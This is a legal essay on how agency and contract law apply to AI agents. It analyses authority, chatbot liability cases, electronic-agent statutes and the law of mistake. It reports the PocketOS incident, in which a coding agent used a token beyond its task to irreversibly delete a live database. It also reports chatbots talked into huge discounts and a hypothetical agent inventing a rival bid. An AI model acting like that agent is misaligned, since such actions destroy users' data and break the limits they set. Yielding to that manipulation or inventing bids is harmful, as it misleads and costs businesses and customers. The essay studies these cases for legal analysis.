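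Many AI agents generate written reasoning before they act, and a deployer can keep it as the closest thing to a record of what the agent believed at the time. But if the prompt was vague, a court that took this reasoning at face value would find authority for almost anything, because a model can nearly always produce a plausible reason why the principal would approve. The reasoning may also not reflect what led to the act. Kolt cites "Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think", by Miles Turpin and colleagues, on such unfaithful explanations.

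Requiring a claimant to prove authority from the log would also discourage deployers from keeping logs, since a deployer without one would be safer. Logs are more useful for showing what information the software had. If the log includes an email in which the manager rejects long contracts, it is hard to argue that the manager seemed to want one.

Section 2.02 already applies the standard of a reasonable human in the agent's place when the agent has no special knowledge of what the principal meant. A court would interpret the vague prompt in light of trade custom, the wholesaler's past purchases and the size of the commitment. Kolt also cites Ayres and Balkin, who argue that because AI systems have no intentions of their own, the law can judge them by objective standards and ascribed intentions. This method doesn't require a court to find that the model believed anything.

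The standard does require deciding what the imaginary human knows. The wholesaler's AI agent can access a mailbox that may contain thousands of messages. A human buyer wouldn't have read them all before placing an order, but software might have searched them in seconds. A more serious difficulty is that AI agents sometimes make mistakes that no competent person would make. The stranger the act, the more easily the deployer can show that no reasonable buyer would have thought it authorized. If deployers can use the standard as a defense against third parties, it could therefore give them more protection when their software behaves worse.

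**The principal's words and settings.** A court could interpret the prompt, spending limits and approval requirements together, as it would a written document, without considering what the agent believed. The evidence would usually be available, and deployers would have a reason to write clearer instructions. Because the wholesaler's prompt was vague, the court would rely mostly on the settings. An order under $50,000 that needed no approval would look authorized, whatever the manager privately thought.

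This approach nearly treats permissions as authority. It works tolerably well when somebody chose the limits, but badly when the agent has access that nobody intended to give it. It could also exclude past practice, which is often better evidence of a principal's wishes than a two-sentence prompt.

The reasonable-human standard seems the best of the three, provided the court treats deliberate settings as part of the context and uses logs to establish what information the software had. It fits the text of section 2.02 and prevents a model's own account from deciding the case. It still handles strange acts poorly, so third parties would need some protection that does not depend on actual authority.

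### A million dollars and a one-year contract

Kolt's user, who wants to turn $100,000 into $1 million, gives the AI agent a goal but says almost nothing about how to reach it. Buying goods to sell, paying the platform's fees and advertising are incidental to that goal. Borrowing another $200,000 probably isn't, because the user named the amount to invest. Nobody can expect a tenfold return in a few months without taking large risks, so a reasonable agent could believe that this user accepted them. The user may well have authorized the purchases even if the AI agent loses the whole $100,000 on a legal but unlucky choice of product.

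The instruction less clearly authorizes methods that a human agent would recognize as improper. Kolt describes an AI agent that makes an online business profitable through ethically dubious practices, which are much harder to measure than profit. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that an AI system will often push whatever its objective omits "to an extreme value". An instruction to make money does not imply permission to deceive customers, and section 8.09 requires an agent to follow lawful instructions. A court that relied only on the user's words and settings might find it harder to explain why the deception was unauthorized, since the user never mentioned honesty.

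Kolt also asks whether the AI agent could pass some of the work to others, such as human crowd workers or other AI agents. Under the Restatement, an agent can normally appoint a subagent only if it reasonably believes, based on what the principal said or did, that the principal consents. The exception is an emergency in which the agent can't reach the principal and must protect the principal's interests, and a deadline of a few months doesn't qualify. But if the user chose a product that the developer advertised as a team of cooperating agents, that choice would be fairly good evidence of consent to the other AI agents.

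In Act A, the wholesaler's AI agent was assigned to buy stock, and the $48,000 price was within its limit. A one-year commitment can be an ordinary way to get a low price. But the limit applied to each order, which suggests that the wholesaler had single purchases in mind. A non-cancellable contract also prevents the wholesaler from switching to a cheaper supplier, even though its stated aim was the lowest cost.

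Past practice would probably decide the question under the reasonable-human standard. If the wholesaler's buyers had regularly signed annual contracts, the supplier would have a strong case. If they had never committed to more than a month, a careful buyer would have asked the manager first. The supplier would do better under a test of words and settings, since the price was within the limit and the wholesaler had not required approval. The recorded reasoning might not settle the question, because it might include a price comparison but nothing about the cancellation terms.

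### The PocketOS deletion

The PocketOS incident is a harder test of the idea that permissions show authority. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* is a first-hand account by the company's founder, Crane. The coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of a system used for testing. A credential problem led it to send the deletion command to Railway, the company that hosted the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

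The agent used a token that PocketOS had created for adding and removing web domains. Crane says that nobody there knew it could also delete storage volumes, and that they would never have stored it if they had. He also complained that customers could not restrict what a token could do. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies for Railway that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway's process did not make it obvious which one to choose. He also writes that the agent "wasn't told to delete a database".

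The agent clearly had no express authority to delete the volume, so the question is whether the deletion was incidental to its task. The project's rules prohibited destructive or irreversible commands in git, a tool for tracking changes to code, unless the user explicitly requested them. The rule did not literally cover the deletion, which went through Railway's programming interface. But a reasonable engineer would have understood the rule's purpose and would not have concluded that deleting a live database by other means was acceptable.

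Crane later asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. This reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of what the software "believed". Section 2.01 concerns the agent's belief when it acts, and the model generated this explanation afterwards, in answer to a question about a disaster. Reasoning recorded before the deletion would be much better evidence.

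Even if the explanation is accurate, it probably doesn't establish authority. A reasonable mistaken belief can support actual authority, and deleting a volume that held only test data might have been an acceptable fix. But a competent engineer would have checked which environment the volume belonged to before irreversibly deleting it, and would have hesitated to use a token from an unrelated file.

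A court that looked only at settings could reach the opposite result, because the token did allow the deletion. Abdelwahab explains that the request was authenticated and that Railway's system treated it like any other valid command. The software therefore had technical permission, but that is almost no evidence of what PocketOS wanted, because the company did not know how much access the token gave.

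Before Railway recovered the data, car rental businesses had customers arriving to collect vehicles but no record of their reservations. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that Crane confirmed the recovery. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that customers could now reverse such deletions for 48 hours. If a human contractor had deleted the database without authority, PocketOS could have sought compensation from them under the duty in section 8.09. It had no such claim against the software, and Crane directed his complaints at Cursor and Railway.

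## Apparent authority: what the third party was led to believe

The supplier in Act A has never seen the wholesaler's prompt, its approval settings or the AI agent's log. If those alone determined whether the wholesaler was bound, the supplier might not find out until a lawsuit forced the wholesaler to produce them. Apparent authority lets the supplier rely on what the wholesaler showed to outsiders. A principal can therefore be bound by a contract that it never authorized and would have refused.

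### Manifestation, belief and the link between them

Section 2.03 of the American Law Institute's Restatement gives apparent authority to an agent "or other actor" when a third party reasonably believes that the actor has authority to act for the principal, and that belief is "traceable to the principal's manifestations". The claimant has to show each of these elements. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2024) notes that actual authority also requires a reasonable belief that traces back to the principal, but the belief is the agent's. When the third party is human, a court deciding apparent authority can ignore what the software "believed". Singapore Law Watch describes the same doctrine in Singapore, where a supposed agent with no actual authority may still bind the principal.

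A principal can make a manifestation through conduct as well as statements. In *The Contours and Composition of Agency Doctrine*, DeMott explains that the Restatement's definition includes placing an agent in a position that customarily carries certain powers. A company that makes someone its purchasing manager indicates to suppliers that the person has the powers customary for that job, even if it never writes to them.

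But the manifestation has to come from the principal. In *Cefaratti v. Aranow* (2016), the Connecticut Supreme Court recounts a 1941 case about a country club whose parking attendants wore green uniforms and whose watchman wore blue. A member asked the watchman whether he could drive and offered him a tip to fetch a car. The watchman drove it into nearby water and drowned. The member's insurer sued the club and lost, because the club had never presented the watchman as someone who parked cars. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Apparent Agency*, the appearance of agency can "never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent".

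This rule matters for software that writes fluent assurances. If the wholesaler's AI agent emails a supplier that it has full authority to sign annual contracts, the email proves nothing by itself. The supplier has to point to something the wholesaler did, such as giving the software a company mailbox, registering it on the supplier's portal, or paying for its earlier orders without complaint.

### Why secret limits do not bind outsiders

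In August 1928, the advisers to the first Restatement of Agency discussed a grocery whose owner had told the manager not to buy sugar. The manager bought some anyway, from a seller who did not know of the restriction. According to DeMott, Floyd Mechem, who was in charge of the drafting, thought the owner did not have to pay, but Warren Seavey, who later succeeded him, thought the owner did. The current Restatement reaches Seavey's result and bases it on the manager's position. Groceries sell sugar, so an owner who appoints a manager leads sellers to think that the manager may buy it.

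The owner created the misunderstanding and could have prevented it by warning the seller, who had no practical way to discover the instruction. The Connecticut Supreme Court quotes an older Connecticut judgment, which states that "the author of the error must bear it".

A system prompt is a private instruction of the same kind. Even if the wholesaler had written "never commit us for more than a month", a supplier who did not know about the rule could still have a one-year contract. Similarly, the limit of $50,000 per order was useful evidence of actual authority, but it can't support apparent authority unless the supplier knew about it. The relevant evidence for apparent authority is what passed between the two companies.

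Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. Under section 3.11, it ends only when the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has actual authority. If the wholesaler takes its AI agent off purchasing on Monday but leaves the mailbox and portal account running, a supplier who hears nothing can probably still rely on an order that arrives on Tuesday.

In Act A, the supplier seems to have a better case under apparent authority than under actual authority. The wholesaler's private reasons for wanting flexibility don't matter under this test, and a purchasing account is meant for ordering stock. The difficulty is the non-cancellable one-year term. If annual contracts are common in the trade, or these two companies have signed them before, the supplier's belief that the contract was authorized was probably reasonable. If the supplier had only sold to the wholesaler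 month by month, and a manager had personally confirmed every larger commitment, the supplier should have asked whether this one was authorized.

A court should be wary of giving much weight to the supplier's knowledge that it was dealing with software, though the wholesaler might argue that everyone knows software makes odd mistakes. A company that uses an AI agent as its buyer invites suppliers to treat it as one, and a general rule excusing companies for their agents' mistakes would give the most protection to those with the least reliable agents. The supplier's knowledge seems more relevant when the order looks like a malfunction, such as the same contract arriving forty times in an hour.

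### Estoppel, apparent agency and inherent authority

Courts often use these terms interchangeably, and the Connecticut Supreme Court calls the area "rife with confusion". The differences between the terms affect what a claimant has to prove.

Estoppel, under section 2.05, covers cases in which the supposed principal made no manifestation of authority. It applies if that person intentionally or carelessly caused the third party's belief, or knew about it and took no reasonable steps to correct it. The third party must also have justifiably changed its position to its detriment. Suppose an employee of the wholesaler tries out an AI agent without permission, and it starts ordering goods in the company's name. A supplier leaves the manager a message asking whether the order is genuine. If the manager hears the message and ignores it, and the supplier then ships perishable goods, the supplier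 could argue estoppel. Apparent authority would be harder to show, because the company had never presented the software to anyone.

Some courts use "apparent authority" only when enlarging a real agent's powers, and "apparent agency" when treating a non-agent as an agent. Section 2.03 covers both situations. The second matters for AI agents because, on the instrument view, there is no legal agent whose authority a court could enlarge. The section refers to an "other actor", but a comment describes such actors as ones who "purport to act as agents", and the Restatement elsewhere classes programs as instrumentalities. Applying section 2.03 to an AI agent is therefore probably an analogy, though a fairly close one.

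*Cefaratti* itself was about apparent agency. A surgeon left a sponge in Lisa Cefaratti's abdomen during an operation in 2003, and she sued the hospital, which said the surgeon was not its employee. The Connecticut Supreme Court set out two ways for a patient to succeed. A patient who chose the hospital because of how it presented itself, and let it choose the doctor, does not have to prove detrimental reliance. A patient who chose the doctor must prove that she would have refused the doctor's services if she had known the truth. Cefaratti had picked her surgeon by reputation, so only the second way was open to her, and the court sent the case back to let her try to prove it.

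A customer who opens a chat window on a company's website is like the patient who chose the hospital, because the customer has chosen only the company, which decides who or what answers.

Inherent authority developed from cases that neither apparent authority nor estoppel seemed to explain. The best known is *Watteau v. Fenwick*, an 1893 English decision. A beerhouse manager had his own name over the door, and the owners had forbidden him to buy cigars. He bought some on credit from a seller who thought the manager owned the business. The court made the owners pay, although they could not have presented the manager as their agent to a seller who did not know they existed.

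The first Restatement's drafters put such cases in a category they called "the third bottle". The second Restatement (1958) named the category inherent agency power and based it "solely" on the agency relation. DeMott objects that this label gave no reason for imposing liability and could extend it too far. In *Menard v. Dage-MTI* (2000), an Indiana court used inherent agency power to hold a company to a contract its president had made, even though the other side knew the president had needed the board's approval in earlier deals.

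The current Restatement drops the category and covers *Watteau* with a narrower rule. Under section 2.06(2), an undisclosed principal may not rely on instructions that reduce its agent's authority below what a third party would reasonably expect if the principal had been disclosed. The rule may be useful if AI agents start to trade from accounts that do not reveal who is behind them, because a hidden deployer could not rely on such instructions in its prompt.

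### False statements and strangers

Apparent authority can also make a principal liable for a tort. Under section 7.08, a principal is vicariously liable for a tort that an agent commits "in dealing or communicating with a third party" on the principal's behalf, or purportedly on its behalf, if actions the agent took with apparent authority constitute the tort or help to conceal it. The rule mostly concerns torts committed through words, such as fraud and misrepresentation.

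The U.S. Supreme Court applied this reasoning to competition law in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v Hydrolevel Corp* (1982). The society published safety codes for boilers, and much of the work was done by industry volunteers, including an executive at a competitor of Hydrolevel. After he and his colleagues met the chairman of the relevant subcommittee, their company sent the society a question about safety devices like Hydrolevel's. The chairman prepared a reply that in effect declared Hydrolevel's product unsafe, and it went out on the society's stationery. The competitor's salesmen then used it to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's product.

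The society was liable even if its volunteers had not meant to benefit it. Their statement carried weight because of the society's name, and the society was in the best position to prevent that kind of abuse. The U.S. Supreme Court also rejected a rule that would have made the society liable only if it had approved the act afterwards, because that would have encouraged it to remain ignorant of what its agents did.

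If a human buyer had invented the rival bid in Act B, section 7.08 would fit well. A buyer who negotiates for a company appears to have authority to talk about competing offers, and the supplier lost $9,000 because it believed a statement about one. The wholesaler would be liable even if it had told its buyer never to lie. Section 7.08 is harder to apply to an AI agent because it requires "a tort committed by an agent", and software is not a person who can commit one. A court could ask whether the same message would be fraudulent if a human had sent it, but that would extend section 7.08.

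None of this helps the buyer in Act C, who lost a reservation without having dealt with the wholesaler's software or believed anything about its authority. The portal's operator may have relied on the wholesaler's login, but did not suffer the loss. An older theory might have covered Act C, because the second Restatement sometimes made a principal liable when the agency relationship had helped the agent commit the tort. DeMott notes that the current Restatement rejects this as a sufficient ground for liability.

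### What the chatbot cases decided

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is the most cited decision on a company's responsibility for what its chatbot tells customers. The tribunal decided the case on a ground other than apparent authority, although people sometimes cite it as an example of that doctrine.

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that a customer who had already traveled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page that said customers could not apply after traveling. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back for C$1,630.36 and applied within a week of the first booking. Air Canada refused the refund, although one of its representatives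 admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

The tribunal treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The tribunal found all of this proved. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another, or should know which part to trust. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between the fare Moffatt paid and the bereavement fare. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

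The phrase "separate legal entity" is the tribunal's summary of Air Canada's position. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot". Under American agency law, at least, that argument would be weak even if the representative were human, since section 7.08 can make a principal liable for this kind of statement. The tribunal avoided the subject of agency by finding that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website".

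The tribunal found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care, but it did not find a contract on the chatbot's terms. Helms, Krieser and Wolf (2024), in *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts?*, write that the tribunal "enforced the chatbot's promise", understandably, since the damages matched the promised discount. Moffatt had little difficulty proving negligence because Air Canada offered no information about what kind of chatbot it used. A company with thorough testing records might defeat a similar claim, but those records would be no defense to a claim based on apparent authority, which doesn't depend on the principal's fault.

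A German court reached a comparable result in 2026 on a different legal basis, the country's unfair competition statute, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). A consumer organization sued after a chatbot for the cosmetic treatment company Aesthetify allegedly told consumers that the company's two doctors were specialists in aesthetic medicine or plastic surgery. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected the defense that the chatbot was a third party and prohibited the false claims, but allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

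DLA Piper suggests that courts may be moving toward effectively strict liability for statements by companies' own chatbots. Two cases are weak evidence of a trend, particularly when one is a small claim that Moffatt argued without a lawyer and the other concerns a prohibition under a German statute. The firm had found no similar American decision by June 2026. Both cases also involved false information about the company's own services, which customers can reasonably expect a company to get right. It is harder to say what customers are entitled to believe when a chatbot grants them a concession.

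### Offers too good to believe

Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* recounts an anonymous Reddit post from February 2026 about a customer who spent an hour persuading a small UK firm's chatbot to create a discount and then to keep raising it. At 80%, the chatbot generated a coupon code. The ordering system did not accept the code, so the customer paid a deposit on an order worth thousands of pounds and typed the code into the order comments. The owner canceled the order and refunded the deposit.

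Hinojosa thinks that apparent authority should hold businesses to such promises. The firm chose to install the chatbot, presented it as an official channel and could monitor it, whereas a customer can't tell which of its promises the firm has authorized. That argument works well for Moffatt's question about a refund policy, but it is much weaker here because this customer had several reasons to doubt the offer. Few customer service assistants can give away most of the price, and one that keeps raising its offer under pressure doesn't look as though it is applying a company policy. The rejected code was another reason for doubt. The firm made the chatbot appear authorized to help customers, and perhaps to offer a modest discount, but probably not one this large.

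The customer in another well-known incident had an even weaker case. He told a car dealer's chatbot to agree with everything he said, then got it to accept $1 for a Chevrolet Tahoe. Helms and colleagues see almost no chance that a court would enforce that agreement. They compare offers that no reasonable customer could take seriously to a 1999 case in which a man tried to claim a Harrier jet that a Pepsi television commercial had jokingly offered. But they think the dealer's chatbot might have made a valid contract at the sticker price, depending on how the dealer had presented the chatbot.

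Most disputes will involve offers between the sticker price and one dollar. Helms and colleagues imagine an order-tracking chatbot that wrongly tells customers they qualify for free international shipping. They suggest the retailer could argue that the chatbot had authority only to report order status. That seems harsh on customers, who would naturally expect a tool that deals with shipments to give accurate shipping costs. A 20% discount during a sale would also be believable, even if the retailer had never approved it.

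Companies can change what customers reasonably believe about a chatbot's authority by disclosing its limits. Helms and colleagues recommend saying expressly that a chatbot can't bind the company, while Hinojosa objects that boilerplate would defeat the reliance that the doctrine protects. The effect of a notice depends largely on how specific it is. "This assistant cannot offer discounts", displayed in the chat window, would make it hard to rely on an 80% coupon. A general warning that AI can make mistakes is much less useful, because customers can't tell from it which answers to doubt.

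### One entity or two

DeMott regards AI agents as instruments, but thinks apparent agency and apparent authority could still provide "anchor points for liability" when someone presents a "non-person tool" to third parties. Mik explains that a rule based on appearances is attractive because third parties can't see a deployer's instructions or tell whether its software is working properly. Under such a rule, the deployer couldn't escape liability by saying it never told the software to produce a particular output.

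Mik doubts that the appearance required for apparent authority exists. The doctrine assumes that the third party sees an agent and, behind it, a principal. Someone who uses a shopping bot on Amazon's website probably thinks of it as Amazon. The tribunal in *Moffatt* took a similar view of Air Canada's chatbot. Customers may not notice software that runs in the background, and if they don't, they can hardly form a belief about its authority.

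This objection is persuasive for a company's own chatbot but less so for software that acts for a buyer. When a consumer shops at a store through another company's branded assistant and the assistant identifies itself, the store does see two parties and may well wonder what the consumer has authorized.

Mik also points out that apparent authority may be redundant, since the user of a tool is liable for it anyway. For contracts, this is mostly right. Helms and colleagues describe a Restatement illustration about a dog whose owner trained it to fetch beer from a shop, which then billed the owner. When the dog began making trips the owner had not ordered, the owner still had to pay because the shopkeeper had no notice that those trips were different. The dog was an instrument with no authority, but the result depended on what the shopkeeper had reason to know. If a court treated the AI agent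 in Act A as a tool, the supplier's past dealings with the wholesaler would matter as much as they do under section 2.03.

The two approaches differ more for torts. If a court applied section 7.08 by analogy in Act B, the wholesaler would be liable for the invented bid without being at fault. That liability would not follow from treating the software as a tool. DeMott's anchor points would therefore be most useful where applying them departs most from the Restatement's text.

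### When software deals with software

Suppose that the supplier in Act A also uses an AI agent to accept orders, and that nobody at either company reads the messages. Mik expects the doctrine to be even harder to apply here. Nobody at the supplier forms a belief about the wholesaler's agent's authority, but a court could ask what a reasonable supplier would have concluded from the same messages. The lack of a manifestation from the wholesaler itself is a harder problem, because an agent's own assurances do not count and nearly everything the supplier's agent receives comes from the wholesaler's agent.

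That leaves what the wholesaler itself set up, such as the portal account, the email domain and the access tokens. In the PocketOS deletion, for example, Railway could try to argue that the company's token created apparent authority. It would still have to show that its belief in that authority was reasonable, which is harder because it conceded that the right choice of token was not obvious.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a more informative sign. Their system builds on OpenID Connect and OAuth 2.0, the protocols that already let people sign in to one service through another or give an app access to a calendar. It uses three digital tokens:

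- An ID token identifies the user.
- An agent-ID token identifies the AI agent and can describe its capabilities and limits.
- A delegation token, which the user signs, authorizes that agent to act for that user. It refers to the other two tokens, and it can include limits on the task, an expiry date and an address for checking whether the user has revoked it.

The user signs in with an identity provider, registers the AI agent there and issues a delegation token. When the agent contacts a supplier, the supplier's system checks the token's signature and limits with the provider before accepting anything. South and colleagues argue that third parties could then confirm an agent's authority instead of relying on appearances, which would reduce the need for apparent authority.

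That would prevent some disputes. If the wholesaler's token limited contracts to three months, the supplier's software could reject a one-year contract automatically. A supplier that ignored the limit could hardly claim that it reasonably believed the agent had authority. The same goes for a supplier that skipped an easy check for revocation, so apparent authority would end sooner after revocation than it does now.

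The system can only check limits that somebody has written down. The wholesaler in Act A had not thought about contract length, so its token would probably have said "purchasing, up to $50,000 per order", and the one-year contract would have passed. South and colleagues recognize a version of this problem, noting that formal permission languages are good at listing the files or accounts an agent may use but much worse at describing an open-ended task. They suggest that users write their limits in plain language, have a model translate them into formal rules, and review the result. The translation can be wrong, though, and users may miss the error, particularly when the rules are long. The system could instead ask users to approve each borderline action, but people who see too many requests start to approve them without reading.

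A signed token would also be a very clear manifestation. DeMott discusses the paper equivalent, a written statement of authority that an agent can show to third parties. A third party can reasonably rely on the document if nothing calls it into question, even if the principal gave the agent narrower instructions elsewhere. A delegation token would work in much the same way, so courts would have better evidence of apparent authority but would still need the doctrine. If the wholesaler signed a broad token and put the real restrictions in its agent's prompt, the supplier would have a stronger claim than it has now.

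## Contracts nobody expected: electronic agents and the law of mistake

If the supplier in Act A also uses an AI agent, perhaps nobody there formed a belief about what the wholesaler's software had authority to sign. Contract law can bind the wholesaler without that belief, and without treating the software as a legal agent. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), the English judge Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by presenting it as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by putting money in. The owner doesn't need to know that the customer exists.

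A ticket machine offers one deal, which its owner chose. An AI agent may set the price, quantity and length of a contract, so it matters much more whether its output counts as the deployer's own act, and when the deployer can get out of a deal that none of its people would have made.

### The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act

The main American statute on the first point is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), a model text for states to enact. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act applies when the parties have agreed to deal electronically, and a court can infer that agreement from their conduct. A wholesaler that orders through a supplier's portal has almost certainly agreed.

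The Act uses the term "electronic agent" for software that acts without a person's review. Despite the name, an official comment describes this software as a tool with "no independent volition of its own". The instrument view therefore appeared in the commentary to a contract statute seven years before the Restatement of Agency.

Section 9 attributes an electronic record or signature to a person "if it was the act of the person". Under the comment to that section, a person's acts include those of their electronic agents, such as a computer that issues a purchase order in its owner's name when stock data fall within set parameters. The owner can still argue that the order came from somebody else, such as a hacker, and either side can use security records as evidence. Even if the record is attributed to the owner, its meaning and enforceability still depend on the context, the parties' agreement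 and other law.

Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* is one enacted version. The drafters explain that "the requisite intention flows from the programing and use of the machine". The wholesaler therefore can't defend itself by proving that nobody read the one-year contract.

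In the comments, the drafters mostly assume software that can act only within its preset programming. But they also foresaw programs that would act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and suggested that courts could interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly. A deployer might therefore argue that its AI agent's choice was too independent to count as the deployer's own act. This argument looks weak because the drafters wanted courts to accommodate new software and wrote the Act to remove doubts about automated contracts.

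Section 10 lets some people undo an error, but rarely a deployer whose own AI agent went wrong. The main right belongs to an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as a shopper who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a website that gives no chance to correct the order. To undo the order, the shopper must tell the seller promptly after discovering the error, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have benefited from them. A confirmation screen removes this right, so sellers have a good reason to add one.

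An official comment confirms that this right covers only errors by individuals. If an electronic agent makes the error, the parties generally must rely on the law of mistake. Consumers who shop through AI agents may therefore lose some protection. If a shopper asks an assistant for 100 envelopes and it orders 1,000, the shopper made no error in dealing with the store's system.

A careful deployer could probably use another part of section 10, which applies when the parties have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors. Suppose the wholesaler and the supplier agree to confirm large orders with a second message. If the wholesaler follows the procedure and the supplier doesn't, the wholesaler can avoid an erroneous order that the check would have caught.

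The federal E-SIGN Act also recognizes contracts formed by electronic agents, including in New York. It requires the agent's action to be "legally attributable to the person to be bound" (quoted in TinyFish's *The Load Bearing Word*), but courts have to look to other law for the test for attribution.

### When a mistake undoes a contract

A mistake is unilateral if only one side makes it. Under section 153 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, another of the American Law Institute's statements of the common law, the mistaken side can sometimes avoid the contract. The mistake must concern a basic assumption behind the contract and make the exchange materially worse for the mistaken side, and that side must not have borne the risk of the mistake. The other side must also have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, unless enforcing the contract would be unconscionable.

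In a sale between two businesses, the other side's knowledge of the mistake will usually be the hardest thing to prove. The requirement makes sense because it protects a supplier who had no reason to notice a mistake and relied on what looked like a normal order, while a supplier who notices an obvious misprint has no honest expectation to protect.

Two parts of the American test make it harder for deployers to get relief. First, a mistake is a false belief about existing facts, so a bad prediction doesn't count, and "our software will buy sensibly" sounds like a prediction. A deployer would have a stronger case if its AI agent had a fact wrong when it made the contract, such as a misread unit price. Second, under section 154, a party bears the risk if it knew that its knowledge was limited but treated it as sufficient. A supplier could argue that this describes anyone who lets software sign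 contracts unread. If courts accepted that argument, suppliers could knowingly exploit every deployer's errors. Section 157 weighs against it, since carelessness alone generally doesn't bar relief.

The common law in England and Singapore is narrower. The mistake must be about a term of the contract, and the other side must actually have known of it. In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a racehorse trainer bought new oats and said he had thought they were old. The sale could stand even if the farmer knew of that belief, unless he also knew the trainer thought the contract promised old oats. Singapore courts can also set a contract aside in equity, a more flexible body of rules, if the other side should have known of the mistake and acted unconscionably. English courts probably don't have this power.

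### Quoine v. B2C2

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal applied these rules to contracts that computer programs had made with no one watching. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the orders that kept its market active, using a program that took prices from other exchanges. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update this program, which lost access to outside prices, and orders on the exchange dwindled. On April 19, the exchange's software calculated from the thin market that two customers might be unable to repay the ether (a cryptocurrency) they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

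That price came from B2C2, a trading firm. B2C2's software needed a price to work from even when the market was empty, so its designer, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback of 10 bitcoin per ether. That was roughly 250 times the going rate of about 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth some 12 bitcoin, for about 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades. Quoine canceled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

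Four of the five judges held that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2 by canceling the trades. They rejected the defense of mistake partly because the customers had not been wrong about a term of the contract. The programs had arrived at the price exactly as designed, so the customers had been wrong only about how the exchange would operate.

Second, B2C2 did not have the necessary knowledge. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, so the majority examined what its programmer knew from the time he wrote the code until the trades. They asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept his fallback price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The morning after the trades, Boonen emailed Quoine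 about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", but the contracts already existed.

Judge Jonathan Mance dissented. He agreed that the mistake was not about a term of the contract, but he would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and market conditions. Boonen's email showed that B2C2 had recognized a serious error as soon as a person looked at the trades. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", Mance wrote. He would have set the trades aside in equity, under which a court can refuse to undo a trade if an innocent third party has since bought the bitcoin.

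The majority thought Mance's test artificial, because the traders had chosen to deal through algorithms and had not bargained for a chance to review the results. This reasoning is sensible for an exchange, where later trades may depend on earlier ones and the operator can write clear rules for canceling trades at absurd prices. It is less persuasive for an ordinary sale of goods that the parties could easily reverse.

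### Why a language model is different

The majority stressed that B2C2's software was deterministic. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for AI that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses systems of this kind that run without a human in the loop.

A court could ask Boonen why he picked 10 bitcoin, but the people who wrote the wholesaler's prompt and trained its model may never have thought about the price in dispute. This problem would remain even if a language model always gave the same answer to the same prompt, because the model would still not contain a price that somebody had picked.

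Suppose a supplier accidentally lists $3,000 pumps at $30, and a wholesaler's AI agent buys a hundred. If only the programmers' knowledge counts, the wholesaler can nearly always keep the pumps at that price, since nobody there foresaw the misprint. A human buyer who spotted the misprint would probably have to return them. Under the majority's test, companies would therefore benefit from knowing less about what their software might do.

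Some of the majority's reasoning still applies to AI agents. The court counted knowledge that people gain after programming, so the wholesaler would be in a worse position if its staff saw an alert about the $30 pumps and let the software keep buying. An AI agent might also record that a price looks like an error and that it should order quickly. A court could treat that record as the wholesaler's knowledge, although DeMott warned against imputing to a deployer what its software "knows". Mance's test avoids this problem because it depends on what a reasonable trader would have understood from the price.

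### The UNCITRAL Model Law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) writes model laws for countries to enact. In July 2024, it adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which expressly covers non-deterministic systems. Under article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", and an unexpected outcome alone does not change that.

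UNCITRAL's guide to the text (2025) lists facts that may identify the user, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The user doesn't have to be the system's operator, so the wholesaler would probably be the user even if another company hosted its AI agent. According to the guide, article 7 does not displace agency law.

Article 8 is an optional rule on unexpected actions. It prevents the other party from relying on an automated action if two conditions are met:

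- The party using the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it.

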